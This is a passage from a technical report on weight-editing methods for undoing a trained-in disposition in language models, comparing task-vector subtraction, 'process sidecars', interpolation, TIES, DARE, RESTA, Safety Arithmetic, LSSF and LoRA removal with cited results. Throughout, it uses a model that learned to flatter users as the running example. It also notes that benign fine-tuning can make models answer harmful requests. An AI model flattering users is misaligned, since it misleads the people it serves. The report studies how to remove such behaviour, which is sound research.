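*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) does include that comparison. Its method, Model State Arithmetic, is for a developer who has kept the old checkpoint, θ0. The developer trains a copy of θ0 on the unwanted material, then subtracts the resulting vector from the current model. The method was tested mainly on facts. One of the benchmarks, TOFU, consists of information about 200 fictional authors, some of whom the model should be made to forget.

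In most of their experiments, the model learned about the authors last. In one, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on data about all 200 authors, then on about 20 million tokens (word fragments) of ordinary web text, before trying to remove 20 of the authors. They also built the target model by training the original Llama model on the other 180 authors and then on the web text.

Before the edit, the model avoided giving the true answer to 48% of questions about the 20 authors. Afterwards it avoided the true answer to 83%, the same as the target model. It also did at least as well as the target on the authors it was meant to remember. The vector had to come from a checkpoint that had not been trained on the 20 authors. When Rezaei and colleagues made it from the checkpoint saved just after that training, that share fell to 73%, and a statistical test easily distinguished the edited model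 from the target.

The edit did less well on a stricter measure. A judge model compared each answer about a forgotten author with the target model's answer, the true answer and some false ones. It matched the edited model's answers to the target's 45% of the time, up from 24% before the edit, while the target itself scored 98%. Holding the edited model to that 98% is unfair, because a model that knows nothing about a fictional author has to make something up, and a second training run of the target would probably make up something else. Even so, the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory*, which announces the method's presentation at a conference in April 2026, somewhat overstates the result by calling the reversal remarkably precise.

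The later training was short and used random web text unrelated to the 20 fictional authors, so it probably changed little of what the model had learned about them. Both conditions make plain subtraction more likely to work, and a developer whose later data is mostly unrelated to the disposition could reasonably try it first.

The vector doesn't have to come from a recent checkpoint. On the RESTOR benchmark, where a model has learned false statements about real people and things, the damaged OLMo model answered 37.6% of questions correctly and the undamaged one 49.8%. Subtracting a vector made from the checkpoint immediately before the damage raised accuracy to 47.8%. A vector from a checkpoint about 3.5 trillion tokens older raised it to 45.7%, while one made from the damaged model itself raised it to only 38.5%. On the fictional authors, however, vectors from the oldest checkpoints worked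 noticeably worse than those from recent ones.

Further training can make a change easier or harder to undo, depending on what the developer measures. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained models on the same stages in different orders and applied the same unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent, to each. The models forgot the most recently learned material most slowly. They also diverged within a few steps, so at most one of them could match a model retrained without the material. *Form and Function* (2026), which measures distance from the counterfactual model in small mathematical test problems, found that older changes needed a stronger intervention. These findings are compatible because later training can weaken a behaviour, making it easier to suppress, while also spreading its consequences into other weights.

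*Form and Function* also covers training that continues after the edit. Many training programs use a running record of recent steps to choose the next one, and correcting the weights leaves that record unchanged. Correcting only the weights usually helped, but it never made later training exactly match what would have happened without the subtracted change, and it sometimes failed badly. A developer who subtracts the flattery and then resumes training would need to correct or reset the record too.

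### Process sidecars

In June 2026 a researcher at a company published a preprint, without co-authors, on how to correct for what later training does to an earlier change. The researcher's method, process sidecars, adds a second term to the subtraction:

θ(edited) = θDK − λτD − γR

R = DT(θ0)τD − τD

R is the change that later training made to the disposition's vector, and γ (gamma) is a second adjustable strength. When γ = 0, this is plain subtraction. When λ and γ are both 1, the two terms add up to DT(θ0)τD, which is what the July model contains. In the two-weight example, R is (−0.75, 0), and subtracting both terms from (3.25, 1) gives (3, 0), which is exactly θK.

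Real training isn't so tidy, and the preprint proves two bounds. With exact values of R and both strengths at 1, the edited weights are no further from θK than

½L‖τD‖²

where ‖τD‖ is the length of the disposition's vector and L limits how fast DT changes as the starting weights move. Halving the size of the original change cuts this worst case to a quarter. For plain subtraction there is a lower bound. Whatever the strength, its error is at least the length of the part of R at right angles to τD, minus the second-order remainder. That part has length 0.53 in the example, the same distance that was left at the best single strength.

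A full table for a model with a billion weights would have a billion billion entries, so nobody can compute R by filling in the table. The developer can instead estimate R with one more training run, which starts from θ0 − τD, the old checkpoint minus the disposition's change, and repeats the later training. The developer then subtracts the new run's final weights from θDK and halves the result, which approximates DT(θ0)τD. In the example, the new run goes from (−1, −1) to (2.75, −1). Subtracting (2.75, −1) from (3.25, 1) and halving the result gives (0.25, 1), the correct value.

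The researcher tested this on language models with between 0.5 and 9 billion weights. Each model learned a public skill, then learned 64 invented secrets tied to particular entities, and then learned to refuse questions about those entities. The task was to delete the secrets and keep the refusals. The target, θK in this report's notation, was a model trained on the skill and then the refusals, but not on the secrets.

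For each trial, an automatic rule searched 24 combinations, with λ between 0.75 and 1.5 and γ between −0.5 and 2. It discarded any edit that left the secrets too detectable, lost more than a tenth of the public skill, or left the model preferring to refuse in fewer than 99% of test cases. From the rest, it chose the edit with the largest refusal margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers refusing over answering. The researcher then tested the chosen edit on new prompts, measuring how far it closed the gap in refusal margin between the unedited model and the target. A score of 0 means no progress, and 1 means the edit closed the whole gap.

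The two-strength edit beat plain subtraction in all 60 of the main trials, across three models. The researcher then fixed the procedure and repeated it on new data, adding a fourth model, and it won all 70 trials:

| Model | Trials | Average gain over plain subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.24 |
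| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10 | 0.35 |

A gain of 0.40 means the edit closed an extra 40% of the original gap. The 70 trials fall into 20 groups that share data, so they aren't fully independent, but the average gain was positive in every group.

Other methods did worse. Gradient ascent on the secrets, combined with training on the skill and general safety, made the secrets harder to extract but wrecked the refusals. Its average score on the 1.5-billion-weight model was −43, which means the edited model was dozens of times further from the target than the unedited one. NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, averaged −1.3. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted material, hardly affected refusal but left the secrets detectable.

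The researcher also tried two techniques from model merging to clean up the vector before subtracting it. TIES, which keeps only the largest entries, improved on plain subtraction by 0.11 in five trials. DARE made no difference. The sidecar edit beat TIES by 0.35 and DARE by 0.47 on average. The algebra predicts this result, because removing entries from the January vector provides no information about how its direction has changed since January.

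### Doubts about the result

The algebra calls for γ = 1, but the search rarely chose it. In the repeat trials on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, it chose −0.5 thirteen times and 2 seven times. On the 8-billion-weight model the split was seven and three. These are the two ends of the range it was allowed to search. (When the researcher extended the range for the smallest model, the search settled on λ = 1.5 and γ = 2.5, inside the new limits but still far from 1.)

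To a first approximation, the error at λ = 1 is (1 − γ)R. Setting γ = 2 therefore leaves the weights as far from θK as plain subtraction does, but on the opposite side, and γ = −0.5 leaves them 1.5 times as far away. In the two-weight example, the misses would be 0.75 and 1.125. Other values of λ change these distances, but the edits seem unlikely to work by bringing the weights close to θK in the way the proof describes. The researcher attributes the benefit of unequal strengths to second-order effects that vary from trial to trial, and accepts that γ follows no general law.

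The sidecar edit may also do better simply because it has two adjustable strengths instead of one. Its search had 24 candidates, while plain subtraction had only four, all of them among the 24. The researcher partly addressed this by giving 24 candidates to a version that keeps γ equal to λ, and choosing both strengths freely still won all 20 trials on each of three models. But no experiment applied the second strength to a random direction, and the researcher acknowledges that the results don't rule out other directions working too. Ilharco and colleagues made a similar comparison with random directions for ordinary negation, and it would be the most useful next experiment here.

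The selection rule also has no upper limit on refusal. It selects the model that refuses most strongly, so it would choose an edit that overshot θK's refusal margin over one that matched it. A gain over plain subtraction therefore doesn't show whether the selected edit fell short of that margin or exceeded it. The equivalent rule for flattery would choose the edit that reduced flattery most, even if the result was far below θK's level.

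The experiment removes a piece of knowledge and keeps a disposition, the reverse of what the January developer wants. The algebra is the same in both directions, but the evidence may not apply to the developer's case. The experiment targeted sixty-four secrets with clear right answers, whereas flattery is spread over everything the model writes. The refusal training was also about the same entities as the secrets, so it was likely to interfere with them. Later training on medicine might alter a flattery vector much less, leaving less for a sidecar to correct. The training runs were also small, with a whole trial taking between ten minutes and an hour, so they provide little evidence about the second-order terms after months of training on a large model.

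### The cost of the extra run

To estimate R, the developer has to repeat all of the later training from θ0 − τD. Repeating it from θ0 instead would cost the same, because both runs need the same data and computers. It would also produce θK exactly, without the developer having to choose strengths or worry about overshooting.

The comparison is even less flattering to the sidecar when both strengths are 1. The edit then simplifies to

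½[T(θ0 + τD) + T(θ0 − τD)]

which is the average of the current model and the new one. The developer would be training a model from a deliberately distorted starting point, then averaging it with the flattering model to approximate something that an undistorted start would have given directly.

The researcher argues for editing anyway because it keeps the convenience of task arithmetic. A developer can make the edit when a deletion request arrives, and can choose its strength from ordinary tests of forgetting, skill and refusal, without the target model for comparison. This is an advantage over methods that need the target for tuning, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer with enough compute for the extra run also has enough to produce the target. An edit could still be preferable if the search found a model that developers liked better than θK, such as one that refused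 more reliably, but the aim would then no longer be to undo a change.

The correction would be worth having if it took much less compute than retraining. A developer might estimate R from a short sample of the later material, but nobody has shown how short the sample could be. In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) tackle the related problem of reusing a task vector on a new release of a model, whose weights have moved. They calculate a few gradients on the new model to find the direction in which each weight would need to move to do the task better, and use the signs to mask the old vector. This needs no training steps, and on image and language tasks it worked better than adding the unmasked vector. However, they were adding skills to a model that lacked them, which is a different test from removing a disposition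 that has been changing inside the same model.

A developer can also prepare for the subtraction in advance. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) used a similar Taylor expansion to study how to remove individual training examples from image classifiers. The paper derived an estimate of the error left by a removal that takes only one gradient computation, then added a term to the training objective to keep that error small. The January developer would have to change the training from the start, before anyone knew there was flattery to remove.

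## Averaging weights: interpolation and model merging

Subtraction needs a vector for the disposition. A developer who has kept only the old checkpoint, θ0, can instead take a weighted average of that checkpoint and the current model, weight by weight:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ0 + αθDK

At α = 0 this gives the old checkpoint, at α = 1 the current model, and at α = 0.5 the point halfway between them. Researchers call this *interpolation*. Like subtraction, it needs no training.

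Splitting the total change into the flattery training and everything after it shows what the average does:

θ(α) = θ0 + ατD + α(θDK − θD)

Interpolation multiplies both parts of the change by the same α. Subtracting τD at strength λ leaves (1 − λ)τD plus all of the later change, so a developer who also has θD, the checkpoint from just after the warmth training, can reduce the January change alone. Interpolation is for developers who lack that checkpoint, or whose model learned the disposition and the knowledge from the same data, as the chemistry tutor did.

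### Why an average of two models can work

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces one that doesn't work. For example, one network's first neuron might respond to horizontal lines and its second to vertical lines, while another network has them the other way round. Both networks work equally well, but in their average each neuron responds to a mix of horizontal and vertical lines. A fine-tuned model avoids this problem because it starts with the original model's neurons in the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly.

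Two networks are linearly mode connected if the error along the straight line between their weights stays about as low as it is at the ends. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues named this property in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They trained pairs of image classifiers from a shared starting point, giving each copy the data in a different order, and found that standard image networks were linearly mode connected once the copies had shared an early stretch of training. A checkpoint and its fine-tuned descendant share all the training up to the checkpoint, so the models between them usually work too.

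If the error curve along the line between the two models' weights is convex (bowl-shaped), the error at any point is no higher than the weighted average of the errors at the two ends. Convexity is not guaranteed after months of heavy training. Even where it holds, the averaged model could still flatter users, because convexity only ensures that the model is competent.

### One setting for two quantities

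Whether interpolation can separate flattery from knowledge depends on how each changes as α goes from 0 to 1. If both grow in a straight line, halving one halves the other, and the developer gets half the flattery with half the medicine. But suppose the flattery follows α² and the knowledge follows 1 − (1 − α)². These curves are invented, but they show how a separation could happen:

| α | Both, if linear | Flattery, if α² | Knowledge, if 1 − (1 − α)² |
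|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 6% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 56% | 94% |

At the halfway point, the model would keep 75% of the knowledge and 25% of the flattery. If the curves were swapped, those percentages would be reversed, and averaging would do more harm than good.

A strongly trained disposition could easily have the bad curve. If a model praises 12% of bad essays at θ0 and 70% at θDK, and the log-odds of praise change evenly along the line between them, the halfway model would praise 36%. If the model praised 99% at θDK, the halfway model would still praise 79%, because halving such a large change would leave a strong preference for praise. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, personality scores rose roughly linearly with the strength of the added vector, which is closer to the straight-line case.

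### Measured curves

Recent experiments have measured such curves for a related problem. Fine-tuning on a narrow task often damages a model's other abilities, and researchers average the model's weights with those from before fine-tuning to repair the damage while keeping the new skill. These experiments measured damage instead of a disposition, so they show that the curves can differ, but not what the curve for flattery looks like.

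Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, worked with a model that, like CLIP, matches pictures with text. They fine-tuned it on the names of 200 kinds of bird, then tested it on those and on 348 categories of bird it hadn't trained on. Averaging gave these accuracies:

| α | 200 kinds in the training data | 348 other categories |
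|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 88.8% | 82.9% |
| 0.25 | 90.9% | 83.6% |
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.75 | 91.4% | 78.1% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 91.1% | 71.6% |

The fine-tuned model gained 2.2 points on the birds used for fine-tuning and lost 11.4 on the others. The halfway model (α = 0.5) kept the whole gain and recovered 94% of the loss. At α = 0.75, 43% of the loss remained, less than the 56% predicted by α², so the real curves were more favourable than the invented ones. These figures come from one training run of one model.

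An averaged model can also score outside the range of its two parents. In a second version of the experiment, the training text included descriptions as well as names. On recognising the 200 kinds from a description alone, the original model scored 34.5%, the fine-tuned model 35.8% and the halfway model 41.7%. This unexpected gain was welcome, but a disposition could also move outside its parents' range, so a developer has to test the averaged model itself.

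Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, found a similar separation in language models for customer support. One specialist, built on the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5-9B, learned to reply to a call transcript with a category for the call's outcome, such as "voicemail success". It then did almost everything else badly. Its meeting summaries scored 3.5 out of 100 for word overlap with a reference summary, down from 52.4 before training. The specialist had probably learned to reply with a label whatever the request, which is the closest thing to a disposition in these experiments.

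As averaging moved the weights back toward the original, the damage shrank well before the skill did. At α = 0.2, the model scored 77.8 on call outcomes, compared with 49.8 for the original and 84.4 for the specialist, keeping about 81% of the gain. On listing the tasks left to do after a call, it scored 46.7, compared with 49.2 for the original and 3.6 for the specialist, so only about 5% of the damage remained. Identifying the purpose of a call was more fragile. The model lost most of its score on that task between α = 0.2 and α = 0.4, so a developer who hadn't tested it might have set α too high.

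Model size also mattered. At α = 0.5 on the company's own data, averaging raised the 9-billion-weight specialists' scores by 16.3 points on other tasks and even by 1.7 points on their own. It raised the 0.6-billion-weight specialists' scores by only 2.0 points on other tasks and lowered them by 9.6 points on their own.

In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to robots and called the method RETAIN. They taught a general-purpose robot controller to wipe a whiteboard from about 50 demonstrations and, separately, to put dishes in a rack from about 100. In scenes with different objects, backgrounds or camera angles from the demonstrations, ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded in about 30 to 50% of attempts. The averaged controllers succeeded in close to 80% on the whiteboard task and over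 60% on the dishes task. They also did as well as the original controller on 44 other tasks.

In simulation, however, the new skill was almost lost when the average was too close to the old controller. A developer who needed a low α to suppress a persistent disposition would lose a skill like this. Averaging also improved performance in unfamiliar scenes more when the original controller had been trained on more data.

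Yadav and colleagues also averaged repeatedly, merging each newly trained controller with the one it had started from, then training the next skill from the result. If δ is the change from the latest round of training, each merge gives

θ(new) = θ(previous) + αδ

Averaging a model with the previous month's version shrinks only the latest change. A company that did this every month would protect older skills, but it would also protect the flattery the model learned in January. To reduce the flattery, it would have to average with a checkpoint from before January.

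### Values that training doesn't set

Many image networks store normalisation statistics as well as trained weights. These statistics are running averages of the size of the network's internal signals, which the network uses to rescale new signals. A program that averages only the trained weights would leave the statistics at their values after fine-tuning.

*Losing the name before the box* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied this in object detectors, networks that draw boxes around things in pictures. Fine-tuning a detector on a narrow set of objects raised its accuracy on that set, but the share of other kinds of objects that it boxed fell by 5 to 63 points on the stricter of two measures. Mixing back a quarter of the old detector, including its statistics (α = 0.75 in the formula above), recovered some of the loss in every combination of three designs and two subject areas. It lowered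 accuracy on the narrow set by at most 2.47 points.

For one design, they separated the stored running averages from the weights. The usual advice is to recalculate these averages on the new data. This did not clearly change accuracy on the narrow set, but the share of other objects that the model boxed fell by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points. Moving the averages back towards their old values recovered most of that loss. Most language models don't store running averages of this kind, but the formula has to cover whatever a model does store.

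### Resetting only some of the weights

If flattery and knowledge depended on different weights, a developer could return the flattery weights to their old values and leave the rest alone. In general terms,

θ(edited) = θ0 + m ⊙ (θDK − θ0)

where ⊙ means multiplying position by position and m, the mask, has one number for each weight. A 0 resets the weight, and a 1 leaves it as it is. Ordinary interpolation uses the same number everywhere.

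The two-weight network from earlier shows how much this could help. Its old checkpoint is (0, 0), its current weights are (3.25, 1), and the target, θK, is (3, 0). The best ordinary average, at α = 0.84, is 0.88 from the target, hardly better than the 1.03 with no edit. Plain subtraction gets within 0.53. Resetting only the second weight gives (3.25, 0), which is 0.25 away. This works because the later training did not affect the second weight, so its whole change came from the flattery. In a real network, the developer has to find out which weights changed only because of the unwanted training.

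The easiest way to vary α within a network is to set it separately for each component. The robot controllers have separate parts for vision, language and movement, and Yadav and colleagues gave each part its own α in simulation. In the task where they tried many combinations, the best was α = 0.8 for language and 1 for the other two. Across three simulated tasks, averaging only the language part worked about as well as averaging all three parts.

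Onda and colleagues swapped entire parts between two checkpoints of one of their bird models. Between the 20th and 60th passes through the training data, the model's accuracy in naming the 348 unfamiliar categories fell from 76.1% to 70.8%. Putting the earlier image-reading part back into the later model restored it to 76.1%. Accuracy on the 200 training birds hardly changed, at 90.0% compared with 90.2%. But in three further runs, the image-reading part caused a clear loss in naming unfamiliar birds only once, so a developer can't assume that the part worth resetting in one model will be the right one in another.

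Forgetting-aware pruning resets some of a fine-tuned model's individual weights to their values before fine-tuning. The choice of weights depends on how large each change is relative to the weight's original value, on the theory that a proportionally large change is more likely to have disturbed an old ability. This could help restore a lost ability. But there is no reason to expect the changes that cause flattery to be the proportionally largest ones, so a developer would need other evidence to find them.

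### DARE and TIES step by step

Two model-merging techniques also return some weights to their values from before fine-tuning. Researchers developed them to combine several fine-tuned models without their weight changes interfering with one another. Neither technique uses information about what a change does.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", works on one task vector at a time:

1. Subtract the ancestor's weights from the fine-tuned model's.
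2. Set each entry of the result to zero with probability p, chosen at random.
3. Divide the surviving entries by 1 − p.
4. Add the result back to the ancestor.

With p = 0.9, DARE returns nine tenths of the weights to their old values and multiplies the remaining changes by ten, so the average change stays the same. In DARE's experiments, models could lose over 90% of their changes this way and still do their tasks about as well. By the same reasoning, a disposition learned in fine-tuning should mostly survive too. DARE makes room for other edits and doesn't remove anything in particular.

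TIES, from *TIES-Merging* (Prateek Yadav and colleagues, 2023), combines the task vectors of several models that share an ancestor:

1. Trim each vector by keeping only its largest entries, for example the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes separately, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average the changes that have the chosen sign, ignoring the zeros and the changes with the other sign.
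4. Multiply the merged vector by a strength and add it to the ancestor.

Suppose three models changed a weight by +0.06, −0.05 and −0.03, and all three changes survived the trimming. The negative changes total 0.08 in magnitude and the positive change only 0.06, so TIES discards the positive change and averages the other two, giving −0.04. A plain average would give about −0.007, because the opposing changes would nearly cancel out.

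A developer could prepare for a rollback by training each month's material as a separate branch from θ0 and merging the branches with TIES. If the January branch made the model flatter users, the developer could merge again without it. However, merging can lower quality. Laskar and colleagues merged several customer-support specialist models with TIES, and the result performed worse than a single model trained on all the tasks together. Going from three specialist models to four didn't improve the average score.

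### Adding a restoring vector

Later training sometimes weakens a good disposition, such as caution about dangerous requests. A developer can then make a vector for that disposition and add it to the current model without scaling down the later changes.

An early example, *Chat Vector* (Shih-Cheng Huang and colleagues, 2023), dealt with models that had learned a new language. Meta had published Llama 2 both as a base model and as a chat model trained to follow instructions. The researchers took a version of the base that had trained further on Chinese text, and added the difference between Meta's two models:

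θ(new chat model) = θ(Chinese base) + (θ(chat) − θ(base))

This gave the Chinese model much of the chat model's manner without repeating the chat training. Developers could use the same arithmetic to restore a disposition that later training had weakened.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, did this for safety. Fine-tuning a cautious model on harmless material, such as maths problems, can make it more willing to answer harmful questions. Their method, RESTA, adds a safety vector:

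θ(restored) = θ(fine-tuned) + γδ, where δ = θ(safe) − θ(unsafe)

They had no unsafe version of the safe model, so they made one by training a copy on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Adding δ is therefore the same as subtracting the harmfulness vector this training produced, scaled by γ. Their work is new in the kind of model it edits, one that learned its useful skill and became less safe from the same data, like the chemistry tutor.

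They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects (general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming, and maths) and set γ to 0.5 throughout. On HarmfulQA, a test whose questions were not used to make the vector, the original model gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time. The average across the five subjects was 10.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.5% after RESTA. When they fine-tuned with small add-on adapters instead, RESTA only reduced the average from 18.2% to 5.9%. Applying DARE to the fine-tuning changes before RESTA lowered it slightly further, to 5.4%.

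The models lost little skill. On average, those trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost about 0.5% of their task scores, and those trained with adapters lost 2.4%. The adapter models' largest drop was in programming, from 15.9% to 14.6%.

The vector came from English questions, and the caution it restored carried over only partly to Vietnamese. On a Vietnamese translation of another safety test, the adapter models' harmful answers fell from 53.6% to 27.4%, still far above the original model's 10.2%. A developer who tested only in English would have overestimated the repair.

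### Restoring with less of the vector

A safety vector made this way also contains changes that have nothing to do with safety. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, reduce them by borrowing the trimming step from TIES. They train a copy of the base model on harmful answers, keep only the largest changes, and subtract those:

θ(edited) = θ − λ · trim(θ(harmful) − θ(base))

On models that hadn't been fine-tuned further, subtracting the vector made harmful requests less likely to succeed only when the vector had been trimmed. On the AdvBench test, the success rate of harmful requests to Llama 2 was 19.8% before any edit, 12.9% after subtracting the trimmed vector and 21.7% after subtracting the whole one. For Mistral, another open model, the rates were 61.0%, 39.8% and 63.1%.

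The full method adds a second step that changes the model's internal activity as it runs, which brought the rates down to 6.2% and 24.2%. Only the first step edits the weights, so these larger reductions aren't evidence about weight arithmetic alone. Hazra and colleagues report no significant loss of general ability. They also have a selective version for models edited in one layer to change a single fact. They find that layer by comparing the weights before and after the edit, and apply the safety edit only to it and its immediate neighbours.

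Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, filter the safety vector by direction instead of by size. They work through the model layer by layer:

1. Train a copy of the safe model on 500 harmful questions and answers, and subtract its weights from the safe model's to get a safety vector, δ.
2. Run 128 harmful questions with safe refusals through the safe model and record the layer's outputs.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which those outputs vary. Each direction has a singular value, σ, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for.
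4. Keep the top r directions, as few as possible while still holding a chosen share of the information.
5. Form P, a grid of numbers that keeps the part of a change along those directions and discards the rest.
6. Add the filtered vector to the fine-tuned model: θ(restored) = θ(fine-tuned) + αPδ.

α is the strength of the addition. Step 4 measures information as entropy. Each direction's share p is its σ² divided by the sum of all the σ², and the entropy of a set of directions is the sum of −p log p over the set. Requiring a larger fraction of the total entropy keeps more directions, which restores more safety and removes less of the unrelated change.

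Zhou and colleagues compared LSSF with RESTA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model than the one in the RESTA experiments. The fine-tuning tasks were sorting news articles, sorting questions by topic, and answering medical questions:

| Fine-tuning task | Edit | Task score | Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | none | 86% | 4% |
| News | RESTA | 69% | 51% |
| News | LSSF | 85% | 100% |
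| Question topics | none | 63% | 4% |
| Question topics | RESTA | 25% | 33% |
| Question topics | LSSF | 64% | 100% |
| Medical answers | none | 53 | 11% |
| Medical answers | RESTA | 27 | 91% |
| Medical answers | LSSF | 50 | 99% |

(The medical score measures overlap with a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.)

RESTA did far more damage here than in its inventors' own experiments. The model may explain some of the difference, since in the same comparison RESTA lowered a Qwen model's question-sorting score by only 5 points and did not lower its news score. The chosen strength could also matter, as researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method carefully.

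The near-perfect refusal rates also call for caution. In another experiment in the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 87% of AdvBench requests before any fine-tuning. If the two tests are comparable, LSSF made the model refuse more often than it did originally.

That experiment is also the best evidence that filtering matters. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama to resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Refusals on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but the model's score for following instructions fell from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the filtered part of the change to the original model, refusals again reached 98% and the instruction-following score was 81.9. The training had apparently made the model more cautious while also causing damage that wasn't necessary for the caution. It is unknown whether flattery could be separated as cleanly. Refusal is a fairly uniform response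 to a recognisable kind of request, so its directions may be easier to find than those of a manner that affects every answer.

### What a developer must have saved

All these methods work without the data from the later training, so they remain possible after a company has deleted it or lost the right to use it. They do require saved checkpoints, usually from the current model's own line of descent:

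| Method | Saved checkpoints | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, including RETAIN | the one from before the change | tests for choosing α |
| Resetting some weights | the one from before the change | a way to find the weights to reset |
| Chat vector | a pair from before and after the good disposition was trained in | none |
| RESTA | the safe model | about 100 harmful questions with answers |
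| Safety Arithmetic, weight edit only | the base model | harmful questions with answers |
| LSSF | the safe model | 500 harmful questions with answers, and 128 with refusals |
| DARE | the fine-tuned model's ancestor | none |
| TIES | the shared ancestor and every branch | none |

Saving a checkpoint takes few resources compared with training. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format. A second checkpoint, from just after the January training, would take up another 16 gigabytes. With it, the developer could set separate strengths for the flattery and for everything the model learned later.

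## Removing a low-rank adapter

Subtraction and averaging both act on a disposition after training has mixed it into the model's weights. A developer who plans ahead can instead leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes from training in a small add-on file, called an adapter. Detaching the adapter then undoes that training. Whether knowledge the model learns later survives depends on where that knowledge is stored and which adapters were switched on while the model was learning it.

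### How an adapter works

The most common kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices, and a layer produces its output by multiplying its input by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the entries of W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses

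W + sBA

Here s is a fixed number that sets the adapter's strength. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA is the same size as W. The number r is the adapter's rank.

Suppose W is three by three and the rank is 1. If B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (0.1, 0, −0.2), the rows of BA are (0.1, 0, −0.2), (0.2, 0, −0.4) and (0, 0, 0). Every row is a multiple of A, so the adapter can only add multiples of A to the rows of W. At rank 16, A has sixteen rows, and each row of BA is a linear combination of them.

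A low-rank adapter has far fewer entries to train and store than the matrix it modifies. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, the adapter's factors B and A have 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full matrix.

### What removal leaves behind

If the January developer trained the warmth as an adapter, kept it separate from W and taught the model nothing afterwards, setting s to 0 restores the old model exactly, because W never changed. This gives the same result as a full rollback without needing a second copy of the whole model.

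Developers often merge an adapter into the weights, replacing W with W′ = W + sBA. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) points out that the merged model has no extra weights and runs as fast as the original. Undoing the merge means subtracting sBA, which requires a saved copy of the adapter.

Rounding can also make the subtraction inexact, as it did with the robot controller's 16-bit weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the available values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart and those just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. Merging a change of 0.003 into a weight of 1 therefore leaves it at 1. Subtracting 0.003 later gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.996, so the subtraction changes a weight that the merge had left unchanged. Keeping the adapter separate avoids these errors.

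Suppose the developer stores the material from February to June in a second adapter, K, and trains it while the warmth adapter, D, is switched on. Removing D in July leaves K's weights unchanged. But a language model passes its input through dozens of layers in turn, so switching off D in the early layers changes the inputs K receives in the later ones.

A network of two layers that only multiply (real layers do more) shows the effect. If D modifies the first layer and K the second, the output for an input x is

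(W₂ + K)(W₁ + D)x = W₂W₁x + W₂Dx + KW₁x + KDx

Removing D deletes W₂Dx, the warmth adapter's own contribution. It also deletes KDx, which the two adapters produce together and which was present throughout K's training. As an exaggerated example, let W₁, W₂, D and x all be 1, and let the later material require an output of 6. Training K with D on gives (1 + K) × 2 = 6, so K = 2. Removing D then reduces the output to 3. If the developer had trained K with D off, K would be 5 and the output without D would be 6.

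Removing D is the same edit as subtracting the January change from the July model, so later training causes the same error in both cases. The size of this error for a pair of adapters in a real language model has to be measured experimentally.

Training K with D switched off avoids the problem, because removing D then leaves W plus K, which is exactly the counterfactual target, θK. But until July, users would be using a model with two adapters that had not been trained together.

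If one adapter contains both the disposition and the knowledge, removing it removes both. Training on the chemistry tutor's transcripts would produce such an adapter. So would training the January adapter further from February to June, although a developer who had saved a copy in January could at least try subtracting it from the June adapter.

### How much an adapter can hold

Keeping knowledge in its own adapter is practical only if the adapter can hold enough of it without harming the model. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained rank-1 adapters on between 1 and 3,000 facts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't know, such as the name of a band's member. They then measured how many of the facts the model could recite. They also tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that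 invite common misconceptions:

| New facts | Facts learned | MMLU | TruthfulQA (one correct option) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 66.0% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 98% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 100% | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 57.9% | 29.4% |

A rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, was enough for the model to learn 3,000 facts, but the model's other abilities suffered. Training on ten facts lowered its MMLU score more than training on 500 did, apparently because the model began repeating a few answers. After training on ten facts, it gave less than half as many different answers to the researchers' questions as before.

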